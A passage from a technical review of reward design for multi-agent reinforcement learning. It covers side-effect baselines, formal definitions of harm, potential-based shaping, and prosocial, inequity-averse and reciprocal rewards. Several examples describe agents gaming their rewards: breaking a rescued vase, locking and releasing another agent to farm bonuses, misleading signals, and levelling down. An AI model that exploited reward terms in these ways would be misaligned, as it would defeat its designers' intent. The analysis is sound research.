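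J's value has a similar weakness, because it counts only future rewards. Once J eats its last apple, its value drops. If K's bonus compares J's value at the end of K's turn with J's value at the start, K can earn a larger bonus by keeping the apple away from J until the turn is over. The initial-state baseline also credits or blames K for J's luck.

Comparing with what would have happened if the agent had done nothing removes this problem, since the human would have eaten the sushi anyway. But it led to another problem in a game where the agent earned a reward for rescuing a vase from the end of a belt. If the agent had done nothing, the vase would have broken, so an intact vase counted as a departure from the baseline. After collecting its reward, the agent put the vase back on the belt and let it break. It did this because it was penalised for a difference that was an improvement. If K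 earns a bonus for as long as J stays better off than under the baseline, K has no reason to undo the improvements it makes.

Krakovna and colleagues' 2018 answer was to restart the comparison at every step, asking what would have happened if the agent had done nothing instead of its latest action. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) recommended returning to a comparison that runs from the beginning. In its example, an agent has to open a door to go to a shop, and if it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase in the house. A step-by-step comparison that looks ahead penalizes the agent for the vase when it opens the door. But once the door is open, the vase will break if the agent does nothing, so the agent gets no further penalty for walking away and no credit for going back to shut the door.

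Clipping also causes the missing credit, this time by leaving out gains. A signed step-by-step bonus would lower K's reward when K opens the door and raise it by the same amount when K closes it.

In the same 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues tested an agent rewarded for keeping possible future tasks achievable. Without a doing-nothing baseline, the agent interfered with the sushi about once per episode, because sushi the human had eaten couldn't be used in any future task. With the baseline, it never interfered. When the rewards were estimated by a neural network instead of calculated exactly, the baseline reduced interference from 0.64 times per episode to 0.05. These are tiny games with one learning agent, and the researchers take the baseline policy as given, though they note that it's often unclear what doing nothing would mean. In a multi-agent game, the calculation also requires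 predicting how J would have behaved without K, possibly over hundreds of steps.

Krakovna and colleagues don't intend the baseline to be a safe or admirable course of action. If doing nothing leads to a bad outcome, the agent didn't cause it. In the case of the box, this means K does J no harm if it finds J trapped and carries on eating apples.

### Threats, offers and what J is owed

K might also use the lock to bargain, telling J that the box will open once J hands over some apples. J may well accept, whether or not K locked the box. Philosophers disagree about when such a proposal is a threat and when it is an offer, and much of the disagreement is about baselines.

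Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969) distinguishes threats from offers by comparing a proposal with the "normal and expected" course of events. A threat makes the consequences of a person's choice worse than they would otherwise have been, and an offer makes them better. But "expected" can mean either predicted or morally required. Nozick imagined a slave owner who beats a slave every day, and who one day proposes to skip the beating if the slave does something for him. This is an offer compared with an ordinary day, but a threat compared with how the owner ought to treat the slave. Nozick suggested that when the two meanings give different baselines, the right one may be the one the recipient of the proposal would prefer.

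K's average behaviour corresponds to the predicted course of events and has the same defect as a baseline. The worse K usually treats J, the more credit K gets for treating J well. For example, if K keeps J locked up 90% of the time, J's average value is 2.8, and K scores +7.2 whenever it lets J out.

Later writers tried to settle on one reading. Alan Wertheimer (1987), in a book also called *Coercion*, defended a moral baseline, on which a proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave the person less well off than they have a right to be. David Zimmerman (1981), in *Coercive Wage Offers*, wanted a test that didn't rest on moral judgments. His test depends on whether the person making the proposal is also preventing the other from having a better alternative. K's demand for apples would be coercive if K had locked J in the box, but an offer, perhaps an exploitative one, if K had found J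 already inside.

Zimmerman's test suits a computer game because the record of play shows who locked the box. It roughly matches the baseline on which K does nothing from the start. But it gives an uncomfortable answer in a case from Joel Feinberg, in which a millionaire offers to pay for a sick child's treatment if the child's mother sleeps with him. The test implies that he isn't coercing her, because he didn't make the child ill and his proposal adds to her options. Anyone who thinks he is coercing her needs some idea of what she is owed, and a training process can't learn that from the rules of the game.

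### Two definitions of harm

Two groups working on causal models have turned these baselines into formal definitions of harm, and they disagree about what the default should be. For Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, it is an action. They ask how well off the person would have been if the agent had taken a specified default action, such as giving no treatment:

harm = the expected value of max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility)

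benefit = the expected value of max(0, actual utility − utility under the default action)

Subtracting harm from benefit gives the ordinary change in expected utility. Richens and colleagues use the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients to show why it can be worth measuring the two separately. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20% through an allergic reaction. Both treatments have an 80% survival rate, but half of the patients killed by treatment 2, or 10% of all patients, would have lived without it, whereas treatment 1 kills no one.

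| | Survival rate | Benefit | Harm | Benefit − harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment 1 | 80% | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Treatment 2 | 80% | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |

A signed bonus is the same for both treatments. A bonus that counts each patient's gain but ignores each patient's loss is higher for treatment 2, which kills some patients. Richens and colleagues recommend the opposite adjustment, maximising utility minus λ times harm, with λ above zero. In their formula, a bonus for benefit alone corresponds to λ = −1, and they call an agent with a negative λ "harm seeking".

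They tried a positive λ on a statistical model of the drug aripiprazole, fitted to data from clinical trials. A dose slightly below the most effective one cut harm by 90% and reduced the treatment's effect by only 2%. This result strongly supports penalizing harms more than missed benefits, though it comes from a model and not from patients. The calculation also requires knowing what would have happened to the same patient without the drug, which outcome data alone can't show. A designer working with a simulated game can find the equivalent information by saving the state of the game and replaying it with a different action by K.

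*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines the default as a level of utility. An action harms someone if it leaves them below that level and if taking it, rather than some alternative action, caused them to have that outcome instead of a better one. This is close to the entitlement baseline. If Batman considers giving Robin golf clubs but keeps them, Robin isn't harmed, because nothing entitled him to expect the clubs. He may well be harmed if he is Batman's long-serving caddy and has received new clubs every season. Similarly, not tipping a waiter is a harm in the United States, where waiters depend on tips, but may not be one in a country where nobody expects them. Beckers and colleagues give no general rule for setting the default. They think it a merit of their definition that people who disagree about harm can express this as a disagreement about the default.

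Beckers and colleagues also use a broader notion of cause, which matters when several agents could harm J. Suppose K locks the box a moment before another agent would have done so. On a simple comparison with K doing nothing, K did no harm, because J would have ended up inside anyway. Beckers and colleagues instead hold some facts fixed when they imagine K acting differently, including the fact that the other agent didn't lock the box. J would then have stayed free, so K's action counts as a harm. If two agents lock the box together and either lock would have been enough, the simple comparison gives each of them a score of 0, although J has lost 8.

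Richens and colleagues reply that this counts too many choices as harmful. In their counterexample, an officer decides not to swim out to a drowning soldier, and an enemy sniper shoots the soldier. A second sniper would have fired if the officer had attempted the rescue, so the soldier would have died anyway. But if we hold fixed that the second sniper didn't fire, the rescue would have succeeded, so the officer counts as having harmed the soldier.

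Another of their counterexamples counts against entitlement baselines in general. Alice steals a dollar from Bob, and Eve, taking pity on him, gives him a dollar. Bob ends up with as much as he started with, so if that's his default, Alice hasn't harmed him. With this baseline, K could take J's apples without penalty whenever some kinder agent was likely to replace them. Richens and colleagues can hold Alice responsible for the full dollar by leaving Eve's response out of the comparison, but someone has to decide when to leave such responses out. Their definition also depends on a default action that the user supplies. Beckers and colleagues object that if the default is standard medical practice, the definition implies that a doctor who follows it and triggers a rare allergic reaction has done no harm. Richens and colleagues answer that the right default for this question is no treatment.

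### Harming J and then undoing it

A simpler way to score K is to compare J's value after each action with J's value just before it. This doesn't require judging what J is entitled to or imagining a different history. But if the bonus is clipped so that it ignores losses, K can gain reward by harming J and then undoing the harm. Suppose K locks J in the box, which lowers J's value from 10 to 2, and then opens it, which restores the value to 10. The clipped bonus is 0 for the locking and 8 for the release. K can repeat this until the episode ends and gain 8 per cycle, whereas leaving J free would give it nothing. A signed bonus is −8 for the locking and +8 for the release, for a total of zero.

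Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gave the general form of a signed bonus that can't be exploited through cycles. The designer gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its *potential*. When the agent moves from s to a new state s′, it receives an extra

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the usual discount factor. If the potential is J's value and there is no discounting, F is −8 for locking the box and +8 for opening it. With γ = 0.99, the two steps together come to about −0.2, but K would get exactly the same −0.2 by leaving J free for two steps. So it gains nothing from the cycle.

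Ng, Harada and Russell proved that adding F to an agent's reward leaves its optimal policies unchanged, whatever the potential is. Over a whole run, the potentials of the states in between cancel out, leaving only the potential of the starting state, which the agent can't affect. This rules out the cycle, but it also means a selfish K with this bonus is still selfish once it has finished learning.

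In the box example, later penalties cancel the incentive to free J. With γ = 0.99, K receives 0.99 × 10 − 2 = 7.90 for opening the box and 0.99 × 2 − 2 = −0.02 for leaving it shut, a difference of 7.92. On every later step, K loses 0.10 if J is free and 0.02 if J is still inside. That extra loss of 0.08 per step, discounted over an endless future, also adds up to 7.92. If opening the box would take even a little of K's time with its apples, K's best policy is still to leave J inside.

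Such a bonus can speed up learning when K already has a reason of its own to help J. K may also help J for a while during training, before it has learned about the later downsides, but the bonus can't produce lasting concern for J. Strictly, the guarantee applies only if the potential is a fixed function of the state, and an estimate of J's value isn't fixed while it's still being learned. In games that end, the potential must also be the same at every ending, normally zero. If the designer uses J's actual value at the end instead, the last term doesn't cancel, and K has a permanent reason to care how well off J is when K finishes.

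### Caring about how others end up

A reward of that kind is the basis of Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*. In their main setting, one agent learns to do a task, and when it has finished, other agents use the same environment. The others have already learned what they do, and their behaviour stays fixed. The learning agent doesn't need to know who they are. It has a list of possible value functions for them, with a probability for each, and on finishing it receives its own reward times a weight α₁ plus an extra term times a weight α₂. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues call these weights *caring coefficients*, and they propose three versions of the extra term:

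- *Average case*: the average of the possible values of the final state, weighted by their probabilities.
- *Worst case*: the lowest of the possible values of the final state.
- *No worse than the start*: the same weighted average as in the average case, except that each value counts only up to its level in the initial state.

The average-case reward has no baseline, and subtracting a fixed one wouldn't change what K learns. With it, in the version of the box game where J starts inside, K gets 8α₂ more (ignoring discounting) for leaving the box open than for leaving it shut. The no-worse-than-start reward counts J's value as 2 either way, so K has no reason to let J out. If J starts free, both rewards discourage K from leaving J locked up. K gains nothing under either reward by locking J in and letting J out again, because only the final state counts.

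One of their examples shows how the three rewards differ. Several agents take turns playing with a doll, and each loses a point for every step it takes, so each prefers to find the doll nearby. With the average-case reward, the first agent leaves the doll close to most of the others. With the worst-case reward, it places the doll so that the agent furthest away has the shortest possible walk. With the no-worse-than-start reward, it leaves the doll where it was, because moving it would have made one of the six agents worse off.

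A designer can also set a separate coefficient for each other agent. In a second example, the shortest path to an exit crosses a garden whose owner loses 20 points whenever someone walks through it. A learning agent crosses the garden if its coefficient for the owner is 0 and walks around it if the coefficient is 1. If the coefficient is 10, the agent spends 50 points on a fence, which protects the garden but forces a third agent to take the longer path too.

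The most detailed numbers come from a version in which two agents, K and J, act at the same time. K learns and receives α₂ times J's reward as they act, while J follows a fixed routine. Each agent needs a hammer, some wood and the only key to a factory, and K gets to the key first. With α₁ set to 1, K's behaviour depends on α₂ as follows.

| α₂ | What K learns to do | K's reward | J's reward | Total |
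|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets J use the key first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

K loses 1 point by returning the key but saves J 90, so it returns the key once α₂ exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. K loses another 8 points by letting J go first and saves J 8, so the pair gains nothing, and K does this only when it gives J's points more weight than its own. In a similar experiment where the agents took turns, Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues again found that the total reward was highest at intermediate values of α₂. At higher values, the first agent did a lot of work, such as carrying extra wood to the factory, to save the next agent the same amount of work or less.

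These results show that a small amount of concern can prevent much harm when helping requires little sacrifice. They come from small grid worlds in which the values are correct by construction and the other agents don't learn, so they can't adapt to exploit a considerate K. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues also note that they have no method for obtaining realistic value functions for the others, and that different agents' rewards may be on very different scales. K may also avoid finishing if that would bring a penalty for the state it leaves behind. They prove that this can't happen when there is no discounting, every step lowers K's reward, and K has some way of finishing from any state.

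They also acknowledge that an agent with the no-worse-than-start reward might still do harm, "doing just enough good to counterbalance" it. The reward compares only J's overall value before and after, so K could trample J's garden and then leave enough apples to make up for the damage, and the reward would register no loss. If the value function stands for several agents together, K could give the apples to someone other than J.

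## Adding prosocial, inequity-averse and reciprocal rewards

A caring coefficient creates one kind of *social preference*, a term in an agent's reward that depends on how other agents are doing. Economists and psychologists use such terms to explain why people share money with strangers or turn down unfair deals, and researchers have built several of them into learning agents. A designer could add one to K's influence reward and hope that K will then influence J in ways that benefit J. Whether this works depends on what the added term rewards and how large it is relative to the influence reward.

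### A share of J's reward

The simplest social preference gives K a share of whatever J earns. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, define the reward of a prosocial agent as

(1 − m) × K's reward + m × J's reward

K is selfish when m is 0, weighs both rewards equally when m is 0.5, and ignores its own reward when m is 1. Peysakhovich and Lerer recommend keeping m at or below 0.5, because K then accepts a loss only if J gains at least as much. At m = 0.7, K would give up 2 points so that J gains 1.

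They studied the Stag Hunt, a game in which two players each choose to hunt or forage. Suppose that each gets 2 if both hunt, that a player who forages always gets 1, and that a player who hunts alone loses 2 because the stag gores it. A selfish K should hunt only if it thinks the probability that J will hunt is at least 0.75. With m = 0.5, K also counts the injury J would suffer by hunting alone, and the threshold falls to 0.375.

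Peysakhovich and Lerer proved that raising either player's m makes a pair more likely to learn to hunt together, and that one sufficiently prosocial player can be enough. In simulations with five players, a single prosocial player helped a lot at the centre of a star-shaped network, but had little effect when everyone played with everyone else. In a game where the payoff depended on whoever made the least effort, coordination stayed poor even when all five players were prosocial.

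In the Stag Hunt, both players do best by hunting together, but neither can count on the other to do so. The Left/Right example is harder if K can pick up the 10 that J leaves behind, because K then has to give it up to help J. With m = 0.5, K would be indifferent between the two signals, since the pair earns 10 either way.

Sharing rewards also makes K's learning signal noisier, because J's reward varies for many reasons unrelated to K. Peysakhovich and Lerer note that this can slow learning when K's actions affect J only weakly.

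### A target for how rewards divide

*Social value orientation* is a term from psychology for how a person prefers to divide rewards between themselves and others. McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020), in *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, express this preference as an angle:

actual angle = arctan (average reward of the other agents / K's own reward)

K's total reward = K's own reward − w × | target angle − actual angle |

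A target of 0° means that K prefers to have all the reward, 45° that it prefers an equal split, and 90° that it prefers everything to go to the others. If K earns 10 and the others earn 2 on average, the actual angle is about 11°, which is 34° short of an equal split. K could close the gap by sharing until its reward equals the others' average, or by letting its own reward drop to 2. The angle depends only on the ratio of the others' average reward to K's, so a group whose members all earn 1 matches the 45° target as well as a group whose members all earn 100.

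McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents on Cleanup and on a version of Harvest with separate patches of apples. The agents played in groups of five. In the table, equality is 1 if all agents earn the same and 0 if one agent earns everything.

| Target angles in the population | Harvest total | Harvest equality | Cleanup total | Cleanup equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
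| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, averaging 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The populations of pure altruists earned far more than the selfish ones, but very unequally. Each altruist was rewarded for the apples that others collected, but someone had to collect them, so most agents settled into supporting the group while a few specialised in collecting. The mixed populations avoided this inequality, and in Cleanup they also earned the most. McKee and colleagues chose the weight w by testing populations of altruists, which may have put the other populations at a disadvantage.

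An influencer with a target of 90° would not necessarily be good for J, because its preference is over the others' average reward, and J could be one of the agents that work while others eat.

### Envy and guilt

*Inequity aversion* penalises an agent for any difference between its rewards and other agents' rewards. The economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed the model in 1999 to explain how people behave in laboratory games. Hughes and colleagues adapted it to games played over many steps:

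K's total reward = K's own reward − a × (how far others are ahead of K, on average) − b × (how far K is ahead of others, on average)

The weight a represents envy and b represents guilt. Because agents collect apples at different times, Hughes and colleagues compared running totals in which older rewards gradually fade, and let every agent see everyone's total. They got their strongest results with an envy weight of 5 and a guilt weight of 0.05.

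Suppose K has 10 points and J has 4. Guilt subtracts 0.05 × 6 = 0.3 from K's points, leaving a total reward of 9.7. Envy subtracts 5 × 6 = 30 from J's, leaving −26. In both Cleanup and Harvest, an agent can give up 1 point to fine another agent 50. If J fines K, K drops to −40 points and J to 3. J is now 43 points ahead, so guilt subtracts 2.15, leaving J a total reward of 0.85. J's total reward has risen by almost 27, although the two agents' combined points have fallen from 14 to −37.

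Philosophers call this *levelling down*, meaning that making the better-off party poorer counts as an improvement even though nobody becomes richer. Guilt alone doesn't lead K to throw away its own apples unless the guilt weight is above 1, but envy can make J value K's losses even when the envy weight is much lower.

In the 2018 experiments, guilt worked well in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned up large amounts of waste, and the group earned much more. Envy didn't help there, since fining an agent does little to make cleaning more attractive. In Harvest, guilt helped only slightly, but a single envious agent could stop the others from stripping the field by fining them when they picked too much. The fines used up a large part of the gain. In both games, the benefits disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties.

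They also tested levelling down directly. Two agents collected apples in separate rooms, one with twice as many apples as the other. The agent in the poorer room could press a button to remove the remaining apples from the richer room. Pressing it gained the agent nothing. Selfish agents ignored the button, but envious agents pressed it.

Jaques and colleagues compared their influence reward with these results for inequity-averse agents, which they list as totals of 275 in Cleanup and 750 in Harvest. The influence agents in their first experiment totaled 190 and 1,073, so each approach did better in one game. They report that influence agents that learned to predict one another's actions did better than the inequity-averse agents.

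### When agents have unequal opportunities

Comparing raw rewards is especially misleading when some agents can earn more than others. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two prisoners, one of whom serves five extra years whatever happens because of a previous conviction. If she betrays the other prisoner while he stays silent, she serves five years and he serves three. An inequity-averse agent would treat him as better off, although this is his worst possible outcome and her best.

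To fix this, they rescale each agent's reward so that its own worst result scores 0 and its own best scores 1. The betrayed prisoner then scores 0 and the betrayer scores 1.

To test the problem in a larger game, Demir and colleagues put ten agents in Harvest and gave half of them 0.5 points per apple and the other half 1.5. With ordinary inequity aversion, the low earners fell so far behind that they stopped moving, and the high earners took the remaining apples. With social value orientation, the low earners targeted the high earners with a beam that removes a player from the game for 25 steps. The fairness term rewarded this aggression because it brought the two groups' rewards closer together.

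Demir and colleagues rescaled the rewards, gave a heavier fairness weight to agents with more power over the environment, and let agents pass on estimates of how others were doing instead of seeing everyone's rewards. The low earners then took part again, and the gap in aggression between the groups disappeared.

They also used *Coins*, a game in which two agents each have their own colour of coin. Picking up any coin earns a point, but picking up the other agent's coin costs that agent points (2 in the standard version). When one agent earned three times as much per coin as the other, plain learners took coins of both colours and averaged about zero. Agents with the revised form of inequity aversion learned to collect only their own colour.

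These results come as graphs, so the size of the gains is hard to state precisely, and the designer still has to choose each agent's fairness weight. Rescaling can also mislead when judging K's influence, because each agent's scale runs between the lowest and highest rewards it has had so far in the episode. If K has kept J poor throughout, J's highest reward may be very low, and J will look well off whenever it gets that much.

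### Valuing equality without rewarding losses

A different formula avoids levelling down. Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combine concern for others with a preference for equality:

K's utility = [ s × (K's return)^ρ + (1 − s) × (J's return)^ρ ]^(1/ρ)

Here s measures how selfish K is, and ρ is at most 1. At ρ = 1, the formula is the prosocial weighted sum above. Lower values of ρ penalise inequality more, until only the worse-off agent's return counts.

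With s = 0.3 and ρ = 0.2, the settings Wei and colleagues used in Cleanup, K's utility is 5.4 when K's return is 10 and J's is 4. If both had 7, K's utility would be 7. If K threw away 6 points so that both had 4, K's utility would be 4. Lowering anyone's return never raises an agent's utility under this formula, so K can't gain by making anyone poorer for the sake of equality.

Wei and colleagues call this preference AFP, for altruistic and fairness preference. They tested it in two-agent Cleanup over ten runs, and made the game harder by having half of all cleaning attempts fail.

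| Agents' reward | Runs in which both agents cleaned | Pair's reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| AFP | 9 of 10 | 0.31 |
| Inequity aversion | 2 of 10 | 0.14 |
| Average of the pair's rewards | 0 of 10 | 0.18 |
| Own reward only | 0 of 10 | 0.12 |

In the standard version of the game, both agents cleaned in 6 of 10 runs with AFP and 3 of 10 with inequity aversion. In Harvest, AFP agents earned 0.72 per step, selfish agents 0.49 and inequity-averse agents 0.43, but these figures come from one random seed. Wei and colleagues also tuned s and ρ separately for each game. AFP may do better partly because it uses future returns, whereas inequity aversion compares rewards agents have already received.

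In theory, this makes AFP a better addition to an influence reward than inequity aversion. But K can still harm J under AFP if K gains enough by doing so, and an influence reward increases that gain.

### Adding concern to the influence reward

In the original Left/Right example, J expects a payoff of 5 without a signal, 9 after "Left" and 1 after "Right". If K sends both signals equally often, either one earns K an influence reward of 0.368. Suppose the designer multiplies the influence reward by 10 and adds 0.5 times the change in J's expected payoff.

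| What K does | 10 × influence | 0.5 × change in J's payoff | Total bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signals "Left" | 3.68 | +2 | +5.68 |
| Signals "Right" | 3.68 | −2 | +1.68 |
| Stays silent | 0 | 0 | 0 |

K gets the most reward for helping J, but it still gets more for misleading J than for leaving it alone, because the influence reward is larger than the concern term's penalty for harming J.

If K sends "Left" and "Right" equally often, their influence terms are equal, so K's concern for J determines which signal is better. When the side with the reward changes from round to round and only K can see it, the signals stay equally common whether K lies or tells the truth. K therefore learns to tell the truth every time, even with a small concern weight.

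But if Left is always rewarded, the cancellation doesn't last, because the rarer signal earns the larger influence reward. With the weights above, K settles into sending "Left" about 65% of the time and "Right" about 35%.

The influence term matters most when K has no helpful way to influence J. Suppose K can only signal "Right", which harms J, or stay silent. With the influence reward alone, K would signal "Right" about 54% of the time. Adding the concern term lowers this to 26%, but K stops entirely only if the concern weight is above 0.92. The same problem arises if J starts outside the box and K can change J's behaviour only by locking it in.

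In general, K gains from starting to use a harmful signal if

influence weight × influence reward > concern weight × J's loss

No single concern weight rules out harm in every situation. If J lost only 0.1 from "Right" instead of 4, the concern weight would have to exceed 36.8 to keep K silent. A loss of 0.1 could matter if K imposed it at every step of a long game. But with a very high concern weight, K would neglect its own task to spare J minor inconveniences.

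*Calibrating Artificial Guilt* (Mehta and Shah, 2026) shows how much behaviour can depend on the weight of a guilt penalty. In its experiment, two agents took turns choosing between a safe payoff and a lottery on behalf of both. If an agent chose the lottery and its partner got less than the lottery's average payoff, the agent lost the shortfall multiplied by the guilt weight.

| Guilt weight | Safe choices |
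|---|---|
| 0 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 15% |
| 1 | 40% |
| 1.118 | 46% |

Mehta and Shah note that designers usually set such weights by hand. They derived the value of 1.118 from the happiness ratings of 40 people in a similar task, who made the safe choice 48% of the time. The match with human behaviour is weak evidence for their method, because the standard error of the derived weight was more than six times the weight and each setting had only one training run. The table still illustrates that an agent can have a social preference, such as a guilt weight of 0.5, and behave almost like an agent without one.

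### Limiting J's loss

The designer could forbid K from harming J instead of penalising K for doing so. K would then maximise its influence reward using only actions that leave J no worse off than the baseline. In the table above, this rules out "Right" however large the influence weight is. The designer also doesn't have to decide how many points of J's reward a nat of influence is worth.

But it matters whether the limit applies to each action or only to the average. Suppose J must get at least 5 on average. K can meet this condition by sending "Left" and "Right" equally often, which is also how it earns the largest influence reward. The limit on the average would therefore permit the behaviour the designer wanted to prevent.

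A common way to train an agent under an average limit is to adjust the penalty for breaking it. The training process raises the concern weight while J's losses are above the limit and lowers it while they are below. If K can only signal "Right" or stay silent, the weight would rise to 0.92 and K would learn to stay silent. This method still trades K's reward against J's losses, but the training process sets the weight, not the designer.

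If the limit applies to each action, K can choose only between "Left" and silence. K would then stay silent about 46% of the time, because a signal it always sends doesn't count as influence. The limit prevents the harm, but adding the earlier concern term would give K more reason to help, reducing its silence to 24% and raising J's average from 7.2 to 8.1.

A strict limit on each action can also be too demanding. In a crowded game of Harvest, J might have picked almost any apple that K picks, so K might be unable to do anything. The designer would have to allow some loss to J, and K could then use up the whole allowance whenever doing so increased its influence.

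No published experiment seems to have combined an influence reward directly with one of these social preferences, in either arrangement. Jaques and colleagues treated inequity aversion as a rival method. *Environmental-Impact Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) also separates the two, putting influence and curiosity in one family of rewards and envy, guilt and empathy in another. The PIMAEX bonus comes closest, but the best agent that used its product term counted only J's curiosity reward.

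The two families may be separate partly because they need different information. All of the social preferences above require K, or the training process, to know or estimate J's rewards, which the influence reward does not. The figures of 65% and 26% come from arithmetic on a tiny example, and nobody has checked how trained agents would behave in a game like Cleanup.

### An agent that never harms can be exploited

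Even if a designer could get the weights right, making K harmless may not be a good idea when J is selfish. In the *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose each loses 1 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector loses nothing and the other player loses 3.

A prosocial K with m = 0.5 keeps cooperating with a J that always defects, because K's utility is (−3 + 0) / 2 = −1.5 if it cooperates and −2 if it defects. K loses 3 per round, while J loses nothing and has no reason to change. Peysakhovich and Lerer warned that a partner may exploit a prosocial agent in this way. Hughes and colleagues wrote that their "guilty agents are quite exploitable", because guilt produced cooperation only when enough of the group had it.

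Zhou and colleagues argue more broadly that an agent that only restrains itself cannot restrain others. The same objection applies to a benefit condition. If J takes K's apples, K may only be able to discourage J by lowering J's value, and a strict benefit condition would never reward K for that.

The usual answer in the prisoner's dilemma is *tit-for-tat*, a strategy that cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It did very well in computer tournaments around 1980. Copying the last move is easy when there are only two moves, but in Cleanup no single action amounts to cooperating, so an agent has to learn which long sequences of actions help others and which harm them.

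### Matching how the other agent behaves

Eccles, Hughes and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reciprocity in Complex Sequential Social Dilemmas*, trained two types of agent together. *Innovators* were selfish, while *imitators* also received a reward for treating others as well or as badly as the innovator did:

imitator's extra reward = − (imitator's niceness − innovator's niceness)²

In one version, Eccles and colleagues specified what counted as nice, such as removing waste in Cleanup. In the other, a neural network learned it from the effects of the innovator's actions on the imitator:

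niceness of an action = imitator's expected return given the innovator's situation and action − imitator's expected return given the innovator's situation alone

This is a form of value influence. An agent's overall niceness is a running total of these scores, with older actions gradually counting for less. The imitator scores its own actions by running them through the same network as if it were the innovator. This makes sense only if the two agents have the same abilities and payoffs.

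If the innovator's niceness is −3 and the imitator's is 0, the formula gives the imitator −9, and it can avoid this by becoming equally harmful. It also loses reward for being too kind. An imitator with a niceness of 2 gets −4 when the innovator's niceness is 0. (Eccles and colleagues rescale these amounts so that they make up a fixed share of the imitator's reward.)

In Cleanup, one innovator played with four imitators, and the group earned much more than five selfish agents did. The innovator regularly went to clean up waste, and several imitators joined it. The innovator was still selfish, but it had learned that the others would clean if it did. When Eccles and colleagues let copies of this innovator keep learning without any imitators, the copies soon cleaned less and the group's reward fell, because the imitators had given the innovator its incentive to clean.

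Imitators also made groups more successful in Harvest. In Coins, they did better than selfish agents but didn't match the near-perfect cooperation of an earlier method that trains one cooperative and one selfish policy in advance and switches between them. Eccles and colleagues suspect that switching gives the other player a clearer signal. Their network did learn to recognise harm in Coins, giving an average score of −0.35 to taking the other agent's coin and scores close to zero to everything else.

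### Rewards for returning help and harm

The agents that Zhou and colleagues built to repay help with help and harm with harm are called *Reciprocators*. If K is a Reciprocator, it keeps an *influence balance* with J, a running score of how each has affected the other:

new balance = old balance + J's value influence on K − K's value influence on J

reciprocal reward = old balance × K's value influence on J

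Suppose J lowers K's expected return by 2, so the balance falls from 0 to −2. If K then lowers J's expected return by 2, K earns (−2) × (−2) = 4. Raising J's return by 2 would instead earn K −4. Once K has retaliated, the balance is back at 0 and further harm earns nothing, which keeps the punishment in proportion. If J had helped K by the same amount, the balance would be 2 and K would earn 4 for returning the favour.

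The formula can also reward K when J has done nothing. If K harms J by 2 while the balance is 0, K earns nothing at that step, but the balance rises to 2 because K now owes J. K then earns 2 × 2 = 4 for making up for the harm. This is the same trick as locking J in the box and letting it out again. It works only while each swing counts as a departure from K's usual behaviour in the value estimates, so K would gain less once the estimates had adjusted to the pattern.

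J could also try to manipulate the estimates. If K's baseline for J closely followed J's latest behaviour, J could treat K badly for a few episodes and then collect favours for treating it slightly less badly. Reciprocators therefore update their baselines only every few episodes, using experience from many earlier ones. This makes manipulation slower and harder, though a patient J could still lower K's expectations over time.

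Zhou and colleagues tested Reciprocators in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the average score is about −1 if both players always cooperate and −2 if both always defect. They also included MFOS, a method that learns to influence its opponents by playing against them over many complete training runs.

| Pairing | First player's score | Second player's score |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish learner and selfish learner | −1.98 | −1.98 |
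| Reciprocator and selfish learner | −1.03 | −1.06 |
| MFOS and selfish learner | −0.65 | −1.88 |
| MFOS and Reciprocator | −0.98 | −1.06 |

A selfish learner paired with a Reciprocator learned to cooperate. MFOS exploited the selfish learner heavily but the Reciprocator only slightly.

The agents earned these scores when they could calculate their expected payoffs exactly. When they had to learn from sampled games, the Reciprocator still got a selfish learner to cooperate, but the Reciprocator's own cooperation rose and fell. Zhou and colleagues think this happened because J's behaviour became predictable and so stopped differing from the baseline. The reciprocal reward then faded, and K began to exploit J. This put K in J's debt and made J less cooperative, and the reciprocal reward then pulled K back towards cooperation.

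In Coins, two Reciprocators earned about 8 points per 32 steps, compared with about 2 in the published results of an earlier method that models how its opponent learns. Reciprocators also got selfish learners to pick up more of their own coins. All these tests had only two players, who could see the whole game and each other's rewards. In a larger group, retaliation against one agent could also hurt bystanders.

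The reciprocal reward rewards K for harming an agent that has harmed it, so it violates any condition that each action must benefit the agent it influences. But J, the selfish learner, scored −1.06 with a Reciprocator and −1.98 with another selfish learner, so it was much better off with the partner that would punish it than with the other selfish learner. If the baseline is instead a K that always cooperates, J was worse off with the Reciprocator, because it could have defected every time and scored 0.

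A designer could try to combine the two ideas by allowing K to harm J only when the influence balance is negative, and only by as much as J has harmed K. K would then need reliable estimates of its own losses and J's, and an error in either could lead it to punish an agent that had done nothing wrong.

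## Requiring that the influenced agent be free to refuse

Value influence, caring coefficients and influence balances all need an estimate of how well J is doing. A designer could instead leave that judgement to J by letting K influence J only in ways J can refuse. If J goes along with K, it presumably expects to gain. Jaques and colleagues used this reasoning when they suggested that influence through messages would be safer than influence through actions.

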